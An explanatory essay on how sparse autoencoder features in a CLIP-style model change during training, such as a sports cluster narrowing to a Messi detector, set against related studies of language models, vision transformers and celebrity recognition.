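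Qin and colleagues say the 1% checkpoint came after the first training epoch. An epoch normally means one full pass through the data, which in a six-pass run ends at about 17%. They may have meant a shorter unit. Their code is based on OpenCLIP, an open-source program for training CLIP models, and *Large scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) describes a run of 16 passes over about two billion pairs that was also planned as 256 "epochs". Each of those epochs would be about 130 million pairs, almost exactly 1% of Sparse CLIP's training. This is only a guess, so the percentages are safer to rely on.

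### From sports pictures to Messi

Coordinate 38195 started as an image-only cluster that responded to a group of sports pictures. In the middle of training it responded only to soccer, and by the end it detected Messi in both pictures and text. This account comes from the caption to the pictures of the feature. The paper's main text gives a shorter version that starts with "generic soccer players" and has no image-only stage. The caption is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and appears with the pictures themselves. The difference still matters because a feature that starts with soccer players narrows less than one that starts with sports in general.

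Neither version makes clear when the feature began to respond to text. It may have responded to the word "soccer" first and to Messi's name later, which would make it an ordinary cross-modal category feature that narrowed. Or it may have responded only to images during the soccer stage and begun responding to text as it narrowed to Messi.

It is also unclear whether the feature responded to any text at the start. If the ReLU sets coordinate 38195 to zero for every caption, the text encoder's weights for that coordinate get no training signal from the loss. The coordinate could then start responding to text only if changes in earlier layers pushed its value above zero. A simpler explanation would be that some captions activated it weakly all along. The test used single words, and a feature for mixed sports pictures might respond to "players celebrate after the final" without responding strongly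 to any one word on the list. Measuring the coordinate's modality score on whole captions at each checkpoint would show which explanation is right.

### From a beard to Beckham

Coordinate 40397 became a person detector by a different route. It first detected beards, described as goatees in the main text. Partway through training it detected the actor Ryan Gosling, and by the end it detected the soccer player David Beckham. The feature may have become more specific when it changed from beards to Gosling, if it had first responded to bearded men in general. The later change to Beckham replaced one person with another without making the feature more specific.

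According to Qin and colleagues, another coordinate became a Gosling feature at the same time as coordinate 40397 switched from Gosling to Beckham, so the model still had a Gosling detector. Someone who followed only coordinate 40397 would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing Gosling separately.

"At the same time" can only mean that both events happened between the same two checkpoints. If the change came after 30%, they could be billions of training pairs apart, and the model might have had two Gosling detectors or none for a while.

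A gradual move between coordinates need not affect how well the model matches Gosling's picture with his name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both have the following values on the old and new coordinates:

| Stage | Old coordinate | New coordinate | Contribution to the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| During | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| After | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

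The match is equally strong at every stage, so random changes in the weights could in principle move the concept without making the model better or worse. But Beckham's arrival can make the model worse if Gosling is still on the old coordinate. If Beckham's picture and name have a value of 0.4 there while Gosling's are still at 0.3, each man's picture gains 0.12 in similarity with the other man's name. The loss penalises this, which would favour lowering Gosling's values as Beckham's rise, but it doesn't explain why Beckham moved there. Qin and colleagues leave open whether such changes are "knowledge-driven or noise-driven".

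### Rose hips, sore eyes and British houses

The dog rose feature first responded to red fruits and unrelated animals. It narrowed to rose hips, and then to the dog rose, while still responding to the hips. Hips are the fruit of the rose, so the finished feature is more coherent than the early one. Qin and colleagues call this "clear evidence of emergent multimodal alignment", but they don't describe the feature as starting with pictures alone, so it isn't a second example of an image-only cluster gaining a response to text.

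The words for feature 10884 changed more than its pictures. The feature started with eye makeup products and ended with "conjunctivitis" as its text concept, though some of the pictures that activated it still showed makeup. A change of label like this can exaggerate the change in the feature. If "mascara" scores 0.50 and "conjunctivitis" 0.49 at one checkpoint, and the scores are reversed at the next, the top word changes from a cosmetic to a disease even though the scores have barely changed. The full list of word activations at both checkpoints would show whether the feature had changed substantially.

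Early in training, the British feature responded to pictures of British-style houses, and it gradually came to cover a wider range of places and culture.

| Final feature | At the start | Later | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messi | Sports pictures without matching words | Soccer, then Messi in pictures and text | Narrowing, with a new response to text |
| Dog rose | Red fruits and assorted creatures | Rose hips, then dog roses with hips | Narrowing |
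| David Beckham | Beards or goatees | Ryan Gosling, then Beckham | Replacement, perhaps after narrowing |
| Conjunctivitis | Eye makeup | "Conjunctivitis" in text, some makeup in pictures | Imperfect match between word and picture |
| British | British-style houses | Wider British places and culture | Broadening |

Even the two soccer players' detectors have different histories. Messi's passed through a category to which he belongs, while Beckham's passed through another person.

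### Most features at 1% of training

Qin and colleagues plotted the modality scores of the model's features at the first checkpoint, 1% of the way through training, and found a distribution very similar to the final one, with most features responding to both images and text. For their example features, the top words and top pictures already matched well, even where the concept later changed. The Messi feature, which responded only to images at first, was therefore not typical.

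The main difference 1% of the way through training was that activation density, which combines how often and how strongly a feature is active, was about ten times higher than at the end. In the finished model, the average feature is active for about 0.5% of pictures, or 400 out of 80,000. If the whole difference in density came from how often features were active, the average at 1% would be about 4,000 pictures. The ten pictures that activate a feature most strongly could look equally tidy in both cases.

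High density also makes a balanced modality score easier to get, because a coordinate that is active for nearly every picture and caption can score 0.5 without representing any concept. The matching words and pictures are evidence against this for the example features, but the score distribution alone can't rule it out for the others. Plotting the same distribution for the untrained model would show how much of the balance was there from the start.

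Individual features could have changed modality even if the two distributions are similar. For example, if 20 of 100 features are image-only at 1% of training and 20 are image-only at the end, they could be the same 20 features. It is also possible that all of the first 20 gained a response to text while 20 others lost theirs, in which case the Messi route would be common. Counting how many features moved in each direction would distinguish these cases.

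Even 1% of the way through training may be too late to see how features begin. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues tracked SAE features in two small language models in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 most persistent features were already present at the first checkpoint after the start, less than 1% of the way through.

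Their models process only text, so Sparse CLIP may not follow the same schedule. But if the full run used the same batch size as the smaller trials, about 32,000 pairs, Sparse CLIP had already updated its weights about 4,000 times by the first checkpoint examined, at 1% of training. Most features were cross-modal by then, but many could have started with one modality and gained the other during those updates.

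### How far the examples can be generalised

Qin and colleagues call the features whose histories they show "representative examples", but they don't report how many features changed in each way. The finished model has about 48,500 active features, and half a dozen histories can show that each kind of change happens, but not how common it is.

The choice of examples may also favour narrowing, because they are named for what they detect at the end of training and then traced backwards. If features became broad or narrow at random, with one in ten narrow at any checkpoint, nine in ten of the features that were narrow at the end would have been broader at the checkpoint before. Training would then appear to make features narrower. Picking features that were narrow at the 1% checkpoint and following them forwards would make training appear to broaden them. At least one feature, the British one,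 did become broader.

A feature can keep the same number while its concept changes, as the Gosling case shows. The top words and pictures from only five checkpoints aren't enough to distinguish a gradual change from a sudden replacement. For the dog rose, the published activations are also normalised, which makes it harder to tell whether the feature became stronger or weaker as its concept changed. Because names are missing from the word list at every checkpoint, a feature could respond to a person for some time before any label revealed it.

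All the histories come from one training run. If the same model were trained again from different random weights, it might form a Messi detector from a group of portraits, or not form one.

### Measuring how common each route is

Researchers could start by checking continuity. They would record each coordinate's activations on the same pictures at two checkpoints and calculate the correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_s(a_s-\bar a)(b_s-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_s(a_s-\bar a)^2}\sqrt{\sum_s(b_s-\bar b)^2}}$$

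Here $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the activations on picture $s$ at the earlier and later checkpoints, and the bars are averages. Stecher and colleagues used this measure to match features between separately trained SAEs, and accepted a match only if the correlation was at least 0.5. In Sparse CLIP, researchers could compare each coordinate at the earlier checkpoint with every coordinate at the later one, including itself. The mid-training Gosling feature should correlate poorly with the final coordinate 40397 and well with the coordinate Gosling moved to. Repeating the test on captions would show whether the text response moved with the image response.

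Correlation alone would misclassify many cases of narrowing. Suppose a soccer feature is active for 400 of 80,000 pictures and later becomes a Messi feature active for 50, 45 of which were in the original 400. If the activation value is the same for every active picture, the correlation between the earlier and later versions is only about 0.32. A cutoff of 0.5 would count this as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

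The overlap between the two sets of pictures is more informative. Stecher and colleagues measure how much of one feature's active set lies inside another's, and the same idea works for one coordinate at two checkpoints. With invented numbers, the different routes would look like this:

| Change | Active pictures, earlier → later | Pictures in both sets | Share of later set that was active before | Share of earlier set still active |
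|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 50 → 50 | 45 | 90% | 90% |
| Narrowing | 400 → 50 | 45 | 90% | 11% |
| Broadening | 50 → 400 | 45 | 11% | 90% |
| Replacement | 50 → 50 | 2 | 4% | 4% |

The falling activation density makes it harder to tell whether a feature has narrowed. If the typical feature becomes active for a tenth as many pictures, almost every feature will count as narrowing. The British feature, for example, might be active for fewer pictures at the end of training even though those pictures cover more subjects. Researchers would need to compare each feature's change with the typical change, or compare the same number of top pictures at each checkpoint.

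Feature changes during training can be measured in several ways. Stecher and colleagues tracked feature births, deaths, broadening and narrowing. They counted an event once for each feature and each piece of text where it occurred. In the smaller model, they recorded about 1.29 million births in the first 1% of training, 154,000 between 1% and 7%, and 91,000 in the rest. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) reports the share of stable features and how many epochs the average feature stays active, while *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) compares each feature's direction with its final direction.

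Researchers could find out how often image-only clusters become cross-modal by calculating every feature's modality score at each checkpoint, using matched pictures and captions, and counting the changes. They would also need to check that the picture and caption responses agree in content. They would have to identify concepts by hand only for a random sample of features. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen features followed the Messi route, the share in the whole model would probably be between about 3% and 9%. Drawing one sample from the finished features and another from the features at 1% of training would avoid the bias towards narrowing. Checkpoints from before 1%, including the untrained model, would show how the features began.

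Researchers could also follow a concept instead of a coordinate. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Capsule Lens* for 1,000 visual concepts, using photographs with objects labelled by people. For each concept, they find the average direction of its pictures' vectors and how far the most distant picture is from that direction. They compared checkpoints from CLIP's training and found broad changes across the network, not just in a few concepts.

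Such a method could follow Messi's pictures even if his detector moved to another coordinate. But if the whole embedding space rotates, every concept's direction changes without changing what the model can match. The regions also overlap heavily. In tests on two CLIP image encoders, with equal numbers of pictures with and without a concept, only 53% to 55% of the pictures inside the concept's region showed it, on average. Researchers would still need a separate measure of how well Messi's pictures can be told apart from those of other players.

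Interventions would show when a feature starts to affect the model's output. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) expresses a language-model feature's causal importance at three checkpoints as three shares. A feature with shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 is important at the first and last checkpoints but not in between. Researchers could repeat the test of setting Messi's coordinate to zero at each Sparse CLIP checkpoint. An image-only feature should have little direct effect on the match between his photos and his name, because its value for the name is already zero.

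Repeating the training from different random initial weights would show how much these changes depend on chance. Coordinates are numbered arbitrarily in each run, so researchers would have to match them across runs, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did for SAEs. Qin and colleagues' smaller trials would take much less compute to repeat than the full run. But each trial processed only about 450 million pairs, roughly as many as the first 3% of the full run, so the trial models might not reach the stage at which person detectors form.

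## Do other networks also form broad features before specific ones?

During training, the Messi feature became narrower and began responding to text. Qin and colleagues note that open models rarely come with checkpoints from partway through training, which makes it hard to check how common either change is in image-text models. However, researchers have followed features through the training of image classifiers and language models, and others have compared finished networks trained with and without language.

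### Class-specific features in an image classifier

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* follows features in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, as it learns to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes over 300 epochs. At each checkpoint they examined, the researchers trained a separate SAE with 960 features on each of the network's 12 layers. The SAEs received only the vector that summarises the whole picture.

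The researchers match features between SAEs by their activations on the same 50,000 test pictures. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. If five pictures have activations of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9 at one checkpoint and 0, 10, 11, 12 and 40 at another, the correlation is 1, because the order is the same. They calculate two scores for each feature and keep the higher:

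1. They apply the original SAE to the network's activity at the other checkpoint and correlate the feature's old and new activations.
2. They take the SAE trained on the other checkpoint and find the feature in it that has the highest correlation with the original one.

Using both scores can help, because reusing the original SAE can miss a concept that the network now represents in a different direction, while searching a new SAE can miss a concept that the new SAE didn't learn. But picking the best of 960 candidates also makes chance matches more likely. The cutoff is also lenient, since a feature counts as present wherever its score is more than half of its best score at any other layer or checkpoint. If the best score is only 0.2, anything above 0.1 is enough, so even a feature with no good match anywhere can count as present at some layers or checkpoints.

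The researchers measure how specific each feature is by comparing its activation across the 1,000 classes. A feature is class-specific if one class activates it more than twice as strongly as any other. It is a superclass feature if it responds about equally to between two and ten classes that share an immediate parent category in WordNet, and much less to the rest.

| Epoch | Class-specific | Superclass | Other | All active features | Class-specific share |
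|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 | 33% |

Some of the totals are above 960, so they must combine features from several layers.

The share of class-specific features roughly quadrupled, mostly in the first 100 epochs. This supports the idea that networks have more specific features later in training, but the counts don't show how individual features changed. A class-specific feature at epoch 300 could have narrowed from a broader one, as the Messi feature did, or it could be new. Between epochs 100 and 300, the number of class-specific features rose by 202 and the number of "other" features by 225, so specific features weren't simply replacing the rest.

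The counts show no sign of a category stage in between. If features usually responded to a category before narrowing to a class, superclass features should be common early in training, but there were none at epoch 1, when 70 features were already class-specific. The definition of a superclass feature may partly explain this. ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds, so a feature that responded equally to all of them would exceed the ten-class limit and count as "other".

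A class-specific feature still detects a category rather than a specific entity, and training on labels directly rewards the network for telling the classes apart. The SAE also has only 960 features, too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own. The network never receives text, so the study can't show when a feature starts responding to a name.

### Movement between layers

The same study measures whether features move between layers. For each epoch, the researchers calculate a feature's average layer, giving more weight to layers where its match is stronger. If a feature matches equally well in layers 8, 9 and 10 early in training, its average layer is 9. If it later matches equally well in layers 6, 7 and 8, its average is 7, a move of two layers towards the input.

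Features moved mainly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. Where the movement was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most about 4% of the features found at any one layer and epoch moved towards deeper layers. Features in deeper layers settled sooner than those in earlier layers.

Someone tracking a feature in a single layer could therefore think it had disappeared when it had only moved. This movement doesn't show whether broad features come before specific ones, since a feature can change layers without changing what it responds to. The researchers found no notable link between a feature's type and its movement.

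### How a crosscoder compares checkpoints

Studies of language models avoid matching separate SAEs by training a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that processes several checkpoints at once. For one piece of text, let $x_c$ be the model's activity at checkpoint $c$. In the version used by *Crosscoding Through Time*, the crosscoder computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c x_c+b\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_c=D_c f+b_c$$

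Each checkpoint has its own encoder $E_c$ and decoder $D_c$, but all checkpoints share one list of feature activations, $f$. Column $i$ of $D_c$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the product of each feature's activation and the length of its column. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its column in that checkpoint's decoder towards zero.

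The lengths therefore show when a feature is present. If a feature's column has length 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 0.9 at a late one, the feature formed mostly between them. The column's direction can also differ between checkpoints, so a crosscoder can follow a concept even when the network starts to represent it with different units.

Each crosscoder feature has only one activation for all the checkpoints, so it can't respond to soccer at one checkpoint and to Messi at another. A unit that changed in this way would probably appear as two features, a soccer feature that fades and a Messi feature that grows. A crosscoder can therefore show which concepts a model represents at each checkpoint, but not that a single unit changed from a broad concept to a narrow one.

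### From word pieces to grammar

"Crosscoding Through Time" applies this method to three families of language models, each with about a billion parameters, including Pythia, whose developers published many of its checkpoints. The researchers looked for features that help the model choose the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set a feature to zero, and described the ten most important features at each checkpoint by hand.

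These are some of the Pythia features, with the share of each one's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Names and titles of several words | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
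| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reaction" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The features that matter early in training tend to detect particular words or pieces of words, while many of the later ones detect whole grammatical classes. This is the opposite of narrowing from soccer in general to one player. The late feature for names and titles responds to names in general, so it isn't an entity detector.

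The contrast with Sparse CLIP may be smaller than it looks. A feature for "-ans" responds to words that share those letters but have little else in common. A group of sports pictures could likewise be based on visible similarities such as grass and bright shirts. In both cases, the later feature depends less on appearance and more on meaning, even though one covers more cases than the earlier feature and the other covers fewer. The task also affects which features a search finds. Subject-verb agreement depends on grammatical classes, so a search for features that help with it would probably miss a feature for one person.

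The multilingual model BLOOM offers a closer parallel to a feature gaining a response to text. After 6 billion training tokens, some of its important features respond to only one language, such as a feature for main verbs in English. Others, which are important at both 6 and 55 billion tokens, respond to several languages, such as a feature for words meaning "boss" in English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. The researchers conclude that language-specific features merge into shared ones. Their crosscoder can show single-language features fading as shared ones strengthen, but it can't show an English feature gaining a response to French.

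Feature sharing also did not increase steadily. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between the ten most important features in each language fell slightly at 55 billion tokens and was much higher by 341 billion. Hindi shared mostly punctuation features with the others.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used more checkpoints, 32 for each of two Pythia models. Some features existed before any training and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, or 0.7% of the way through training. Their directions before and after that point were almost unrelated. These results, like those of Stecher and colleagues, suggest that Sparse CLIP's first published checkpoint, at 1%, may come too late to show how features begin.

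To see whether complex features form later, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex). More complex features tended to reach full strength later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing. They also found that features that respond to the previous word piece appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

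A network may form simple features before complex ones without forming broad features before specific ones, because a feature can be both simple and specific. In text, a feature for the word "Messi" could be both, since it would only have to detect a few word pieces in a row. Recognising him in photographs is much harder because his clothes, pose and surroundings change. A feature for him could therefore form early in a language model and late in an image model.

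### Visual concepts without words

If pictures come before names, a network should be able to form a visual concept without the word for it. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues tested this on CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), a model trained on recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. CVCL learned in much the same way as CLIP, by matching 600,285 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from the parents.

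Ke and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name the neurons in CVCL's image encoder and found neurons for objects that the transcripts never mention. One of them, in the last group of layers, responds to rugs. To test the rug neuron, for example, they showed the model pictures of a rug and three other objects and chose the picture that activated the neuron most. For objects missing from the transcripts, this method picked the right picture 76.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For objects in the transcripts, it was right 79.5% of the time, while CVCL's usual method of comparing the pictures with the word was right only 36.2% of the time. The image encoder could therefore tell many objects apart that the model couldn't reliably match to their names.

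These scores are probably too high. Ke and colleagues named the neurons using pictures that included the test set, and they could test only objects for which they had found a neuron. Names alone are weak evidence, since even a version of the network with random weights had neurons named after about 28% of the object classes, compared with just under 50% for CVCL.

More convincing evidence comes from a model that learned from the same child's video without any text. It scored 78.0% on the objects missing from the transcripts and 77.5% on the others, about the same as CVCL, so the utterances seem to have added little to these visual features.

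Ke and colleagues also report that adults estimate they learned the missing words at 6.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 for the words in the transcripts. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's visual understanding is ahead of its vocabulary, as an infant's is. But parents use simpler words with a baby, so the words missing from the transcripts would tend to be harder whatever the model had learned.

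The infant study shows that visual features can form without matching words. Ke and colleagues examined only fully trained models, so their results don't show whether visual features form first when matching words are available.

*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares trained CLIP models with an untrained one. It tests whether each category is more similar to its own subcategories than to unrelated categories. For "dog", it takes roughly the similarity of the least similar subcategory, then calculates the percentage of unrelated categories that are at least that similar. Suppose labradors have a similarity to dogs of 0.8 and corgis 0.6, while cats have 0.65 and cars, boats and chairs have 0.2 or less. Of the four unrelated categories, only cats are closer to dogs than corgis are, so 25% violate the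 expected order.

For pictures, the average violation rate was 26.5% in the raw pixels and 27.9% in the untrained image encoder, but only 2.95% after training. Shuffling the category tree raised the first two rates to 51% and 57%, so even the untrained encoder preserves some of the similarity between related things. Violations were much more common in the untrained text encoder and became rare only with training.

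Nguyen and colleagues explain how the text encoder could learn this order from the pictures. A photo of a labrador might have a caption about a labrador, a dog or an animal. Captions about dogs accompany pictures of many breeds, so training pulls the embedding of "dog" towards the average of those pictures. If pictures of different breeds are already close together, "dog" ends up close to "labrador" and "corgi".

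This gives a reason to expect loose groups of pictures before any matching response to words, as in the first stage of the Messi feature. But the proof keeps the image embeddings fixed and describes only the best final text embeddings, while in a real CLIP model both encoders learn at once. Most of Sparse CLIP's features also responded to both pictures and words by its first published checkpoint. Finally, the results concern distances between whole categories, so they don't show that any single unit first responded only to pictures.

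### What language adds

In *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) compared two networks of the same design, only one of which had been trained with language. The first was a ResNet-50 trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. They made the second by training the finished classifier further on the same pictures, this time to predict a vector representing each picture's caption as well as its class. Another model, BLIP-2, generated the captions.

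They then looked for units that respond to faces, bodies, places or written words. A unit counted as face-selective, for example, if faces activated it significantly more than each of the other categories and scrambled pictures did. They used half of the pictures to find these units and the other half to measure their responses. In one of the last layers, the network with the language task had three to five times as many selective units:

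| Units selective for | Classification only | With the language task |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Written words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The units were less selective, however. Lu and Wang measured this with the index

$$\frac{R_{\text{preferred}}-R_{\text{other}}}{R_{\text{preferred}}+R_{\text{other}}}$$

where $R_{\text{preferred}}$ is a unit's average activation for its preferred category and $R_{\text{other}}$ is its average for the rest. A unit that averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else scores 50%, and one that averages 3 and 2 scores 20%. Lu and Wang conclude that language makes units respond more broadly. But the average would also fall if language only added weakly selective units. Two units at 50% and five new ones at 20% average about 29%, even though the original two are unchanged.

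In the plain classifier, the share of selective units rose through the layers and then fell in the last ones, while in the network with the language task it kept rising. A version of CLIP's image encoder with the same basic design also had more selective units and lower selectivity than the plain classifier. But CLIP learned from different pictures, and the network with the language task had extra training. Giving the plain classifier the same amount of extra training without captions would show how much of the difference comes from language.

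These results compare layers of finished networks, so they don't show which features form first. They also don't contradict the narrowing of the Messi feature. Faces and bodies are broad categories, and automatically written captions probably contain phrases like "a man holding a fish" far more often than the man's name, whereas captions from the internet often include names.

Language isn't always necessary for connecting a written word with what it names. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv3, a family of models that learn from pictures without captions or labels. They added a word such as "tiger" to 96 background pictures and measured how the model's output differed from its output for scrambled lettering. They then compared that difference with the average output for photographs of each of 1,000 classes.

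In DINOv3-H, one of the two largest versions, the correct class was among the ten closest 64.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for a CLIP model and 1% for guessing. The smallest DINOv3 tested scored 1%, and older image-only models did no better. Many of DINOv3's training images are public Instagram posts, which can contain writing, so the large models may have learned some of these connections from words that appear near objects or near each other. But DINOv3 has no text encoder, so its features can't be cross-modal.

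Models built on a language model, by contrast, learn about words before they receive any pictures. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile et al., 2026) compares such models before and after training on questions about pictures. In the middle layers, this training brought the activity for a picture closer to the activity its caption already produced. A feature for Messi's name could therefore exist long before the model connects it with his face. But the comparison covers whole representations at only two stages, so it doesn't show whether pictures of soccer align with text before pictures of Messi do.

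## Why do some people get their own detector and others not?

CLIP recognises far more people than it has person detectors for. Radford and colleagues gave several CLIP models photographs of celebrities and a list of names to choose from. RN50x4, the model whose neurons Goh and colleagues studied most closely, chose the right name for 52.8% of the photos when the list had 100 names, and for 38.1% when it had 1,000. Guessing would score 1% and 0.1%. So how a model learns a face and a name doesn't explain why only some people get their own detector.

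There are four candidate explanations. In the table, "shown" means a proof or controlled experiment establishes the point, "supported" means related evidence favours it, and "conjectured" means it is only plausible.

| Explanation | Status for person detectors | Related result |
|---|---|---|
| The loss rewards telling similar people apart | Supported | A higher logit scale makes contrastive models separate individual examples (supported) |
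| Detectors go to people who appear often | Supported | More photos of a person make CLIP more likely to match face and name (shown) |
| People compete for a limited number of units | Conjectured | Embeddings with too few dimensions can lose useful features (shown in a simple model) |
| Networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones | Conjectured | Deep linear networks do this (shown) |

### Two soccer players in one batch

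Suppose a batch contains only two photo-caption pairs, one of Messi and one of Beckham. If the model has a soccer feature but can't tell the players apart, both captions match Messi's photo equally well. The correct caption gets a probability of 0.5, and the loss for that photo is log 2, or 0.69. Raising the logit scale doesn't help, because it multiplies two equal similarities by the same number.

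If an added identity feature raises the similarity of the right caption by 0.05, the loss at a logit scale of $t$ becomes $\log(1+e^{-0.05t})$.

| Logit scale | Soccer feature only | With the identity feature |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 (the original CLIP's starting value) | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 40 (the cap in the model with the Messi feature) | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 100 (the original CLIP's cap) | 0.69 | 0.007 |

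Nobody has measured how much the real Messi feature adds to a match, but this illustration shows why a small difference between two people can be worth learning.

The identity feature barely lowers the loss if the other pair shows a dog. If the dog caption already scores 0.25 below the right caption, the loss at a scale of 40 is about 0.00005, and no further feature can lower it by more than that. The identity feature is therefore useful only when a batch contains similar people. If one pair in 1,000 is about soccer, a soccer photo in a batch of 256 has about a 23% chance of being compared with another pair's soccer caption. In a batch of 32,768, it is compared with about 33 of them. If all 33 tie with the right caption, the identity feature lowers the loss from 3.53 to 1.70 at the same scale, a much larger drop than with one competing caption.

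According to *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026), small batches make CLIP considerably worse at telling things apart because their wrong captions are not varied enough. *FineGen* (2026), which describes a way to build more detailed image-text datasets, says that most wrong captions in an ordinary batch are so different from the picture that a model can rule them out by looking at the overall scene. Such captions do little to help the model learn details.

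One of Radford and colleagues' tests fits this account. CLIP chose the right caption for 91.8% of 515 surveillance images when the alternatives were clearly different. When they added a close alternative, such as a parking lot with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the close alternative 40.7% of the time. Captions that differ only in the colour of a car probably seldom appear in the same training batch, while captions about different celebrities at similar events must do so much more often.

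### What the logit scale changes

The logit scale also affects whether training concentrates on distinguishing groups or individuals. Suppose that, for a photo of Messi, Beckham's caption has a similarity score 0.05 below that of the correct caption, and 1,000 unrelated captions each score 0.25 below it. At a scale of 14.3, the unrelated captions together receive 98% of the push away from the photo because there are so many of them. At 40, Beckham's caption receives 75% of the push, and at 100 it receives practically all of it.

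Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues (2023) describe this effect in models trained on images alone in *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data*. A high temperature (one divided by the logit scale) produced tight groups of related images, while a low one spread individual images apart. They argue that common classes benefit from grouping, but that the model needs to keep each example of a rare class distinct. In one test, they used a logit scale of 1 for the five most common classes of a small dataset and 10 for the five rarest, which gave the embeddings a clearer structure.

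CLIP starts above both values. This suggests that its loss favours telling individuals apart, but the comparison is rough because the effect depends on the spread of the similarities as well as the scale.

Sheludzko, Duka and colleagues (2026), in *MM-TS*, extended the idea to images with text. They grouped the training captions by meaning and used a lower temperature, which sharpens the loss, for pairs from small groups. They also raised and lowered the temperature over the course of training. This improved the matching of images and videos with text. The need for a sharper loss on rare subjects is consistent with detectors going to famous people, because even a famous player is rare compared with common subjects in the dataset. For example, one of their caption groups, for people working in offices, has 69,669 members in a dataset of about three million pairs.

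Sparse CLIP's scale is learned, so it could have risen during training. If it did, the training pressure would have shifted from separating soccer from other subjects to separating the players, which matches the history of the Messi feature. But Qin and colleagues don't report the scale at each checkpoint, so the match could be a coincidence.

The loss explanation is also incomplete, because several shared features could separate Messi from Beckham just as well as one dedicated coordinate could. Neither temperature study looked at individual units.

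### How often a person appears

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes which people get their own neuron as partly random. The selection also seems to correlate with how often a person appears in the dataset and how strongly the public reacts to them. Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model. The dataset dates from 2019, and the team thinks a 2016 dataset would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

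These are impressions from only four models. If 16 people each had a 50% chance of getting a neuron in any one model, on average one of them would have a neuron in all four by luck. Trump's prominence in 2019 makes luck less likely in his case, but we can't tell from his case how strong the link with frequency is.

In the same work, every model had a neuron for Australia, but not every model had one for the United Kingdom, and frequency doesn't seem to explain the difference. Goh and colleagues suggest that a model without a UK neuron represents the country with a neuron for Europe, whereas Australia doesn't belong to an obvious larger group. A soccer player might likewise be less likely to get a detector than an equally famous person who is harder to group with others.

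A controlled experiment on recognition provides stronger evidence on frequency. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues trained 18 CLIP models on about 2.8 million image-text pairs for *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022). The dataset's makers had replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor", so the researchers could control which people the models learned about. They added 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75 named photos of each of 100 actors, and trained three network designs at each level.

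Each test showed a model up to 30 other photos of a person and offered 1,000 names, in 21 phrasings. A person counted as recognised if the right name was the most common answer for at least one phrasing. With one training photo per person, a ViT-B/32 model recognised 24.9% of the actors. With 10 photos it recognised about two thirds, and with 75 more than 95%. The models hardly ever gave the right name for actors they had not trained on. Since the actors stayed the same and only the number of photos changed, the improvement shows that frequency affects recognition. The test is lenient, however, because the model gets many attempts at each person.

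Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested models trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The largest model recognised about three in five of the people who appeared in 25 to 50 of those pairs. As a share of the dataset, these people were roughly 30 to 60 times rarer than the actors with 10 photos in the small dataset, yet the model recognised almost as many of them. The number of photos of a person may therefore matter more than their share of the dataset, though the models also differed in size and training.

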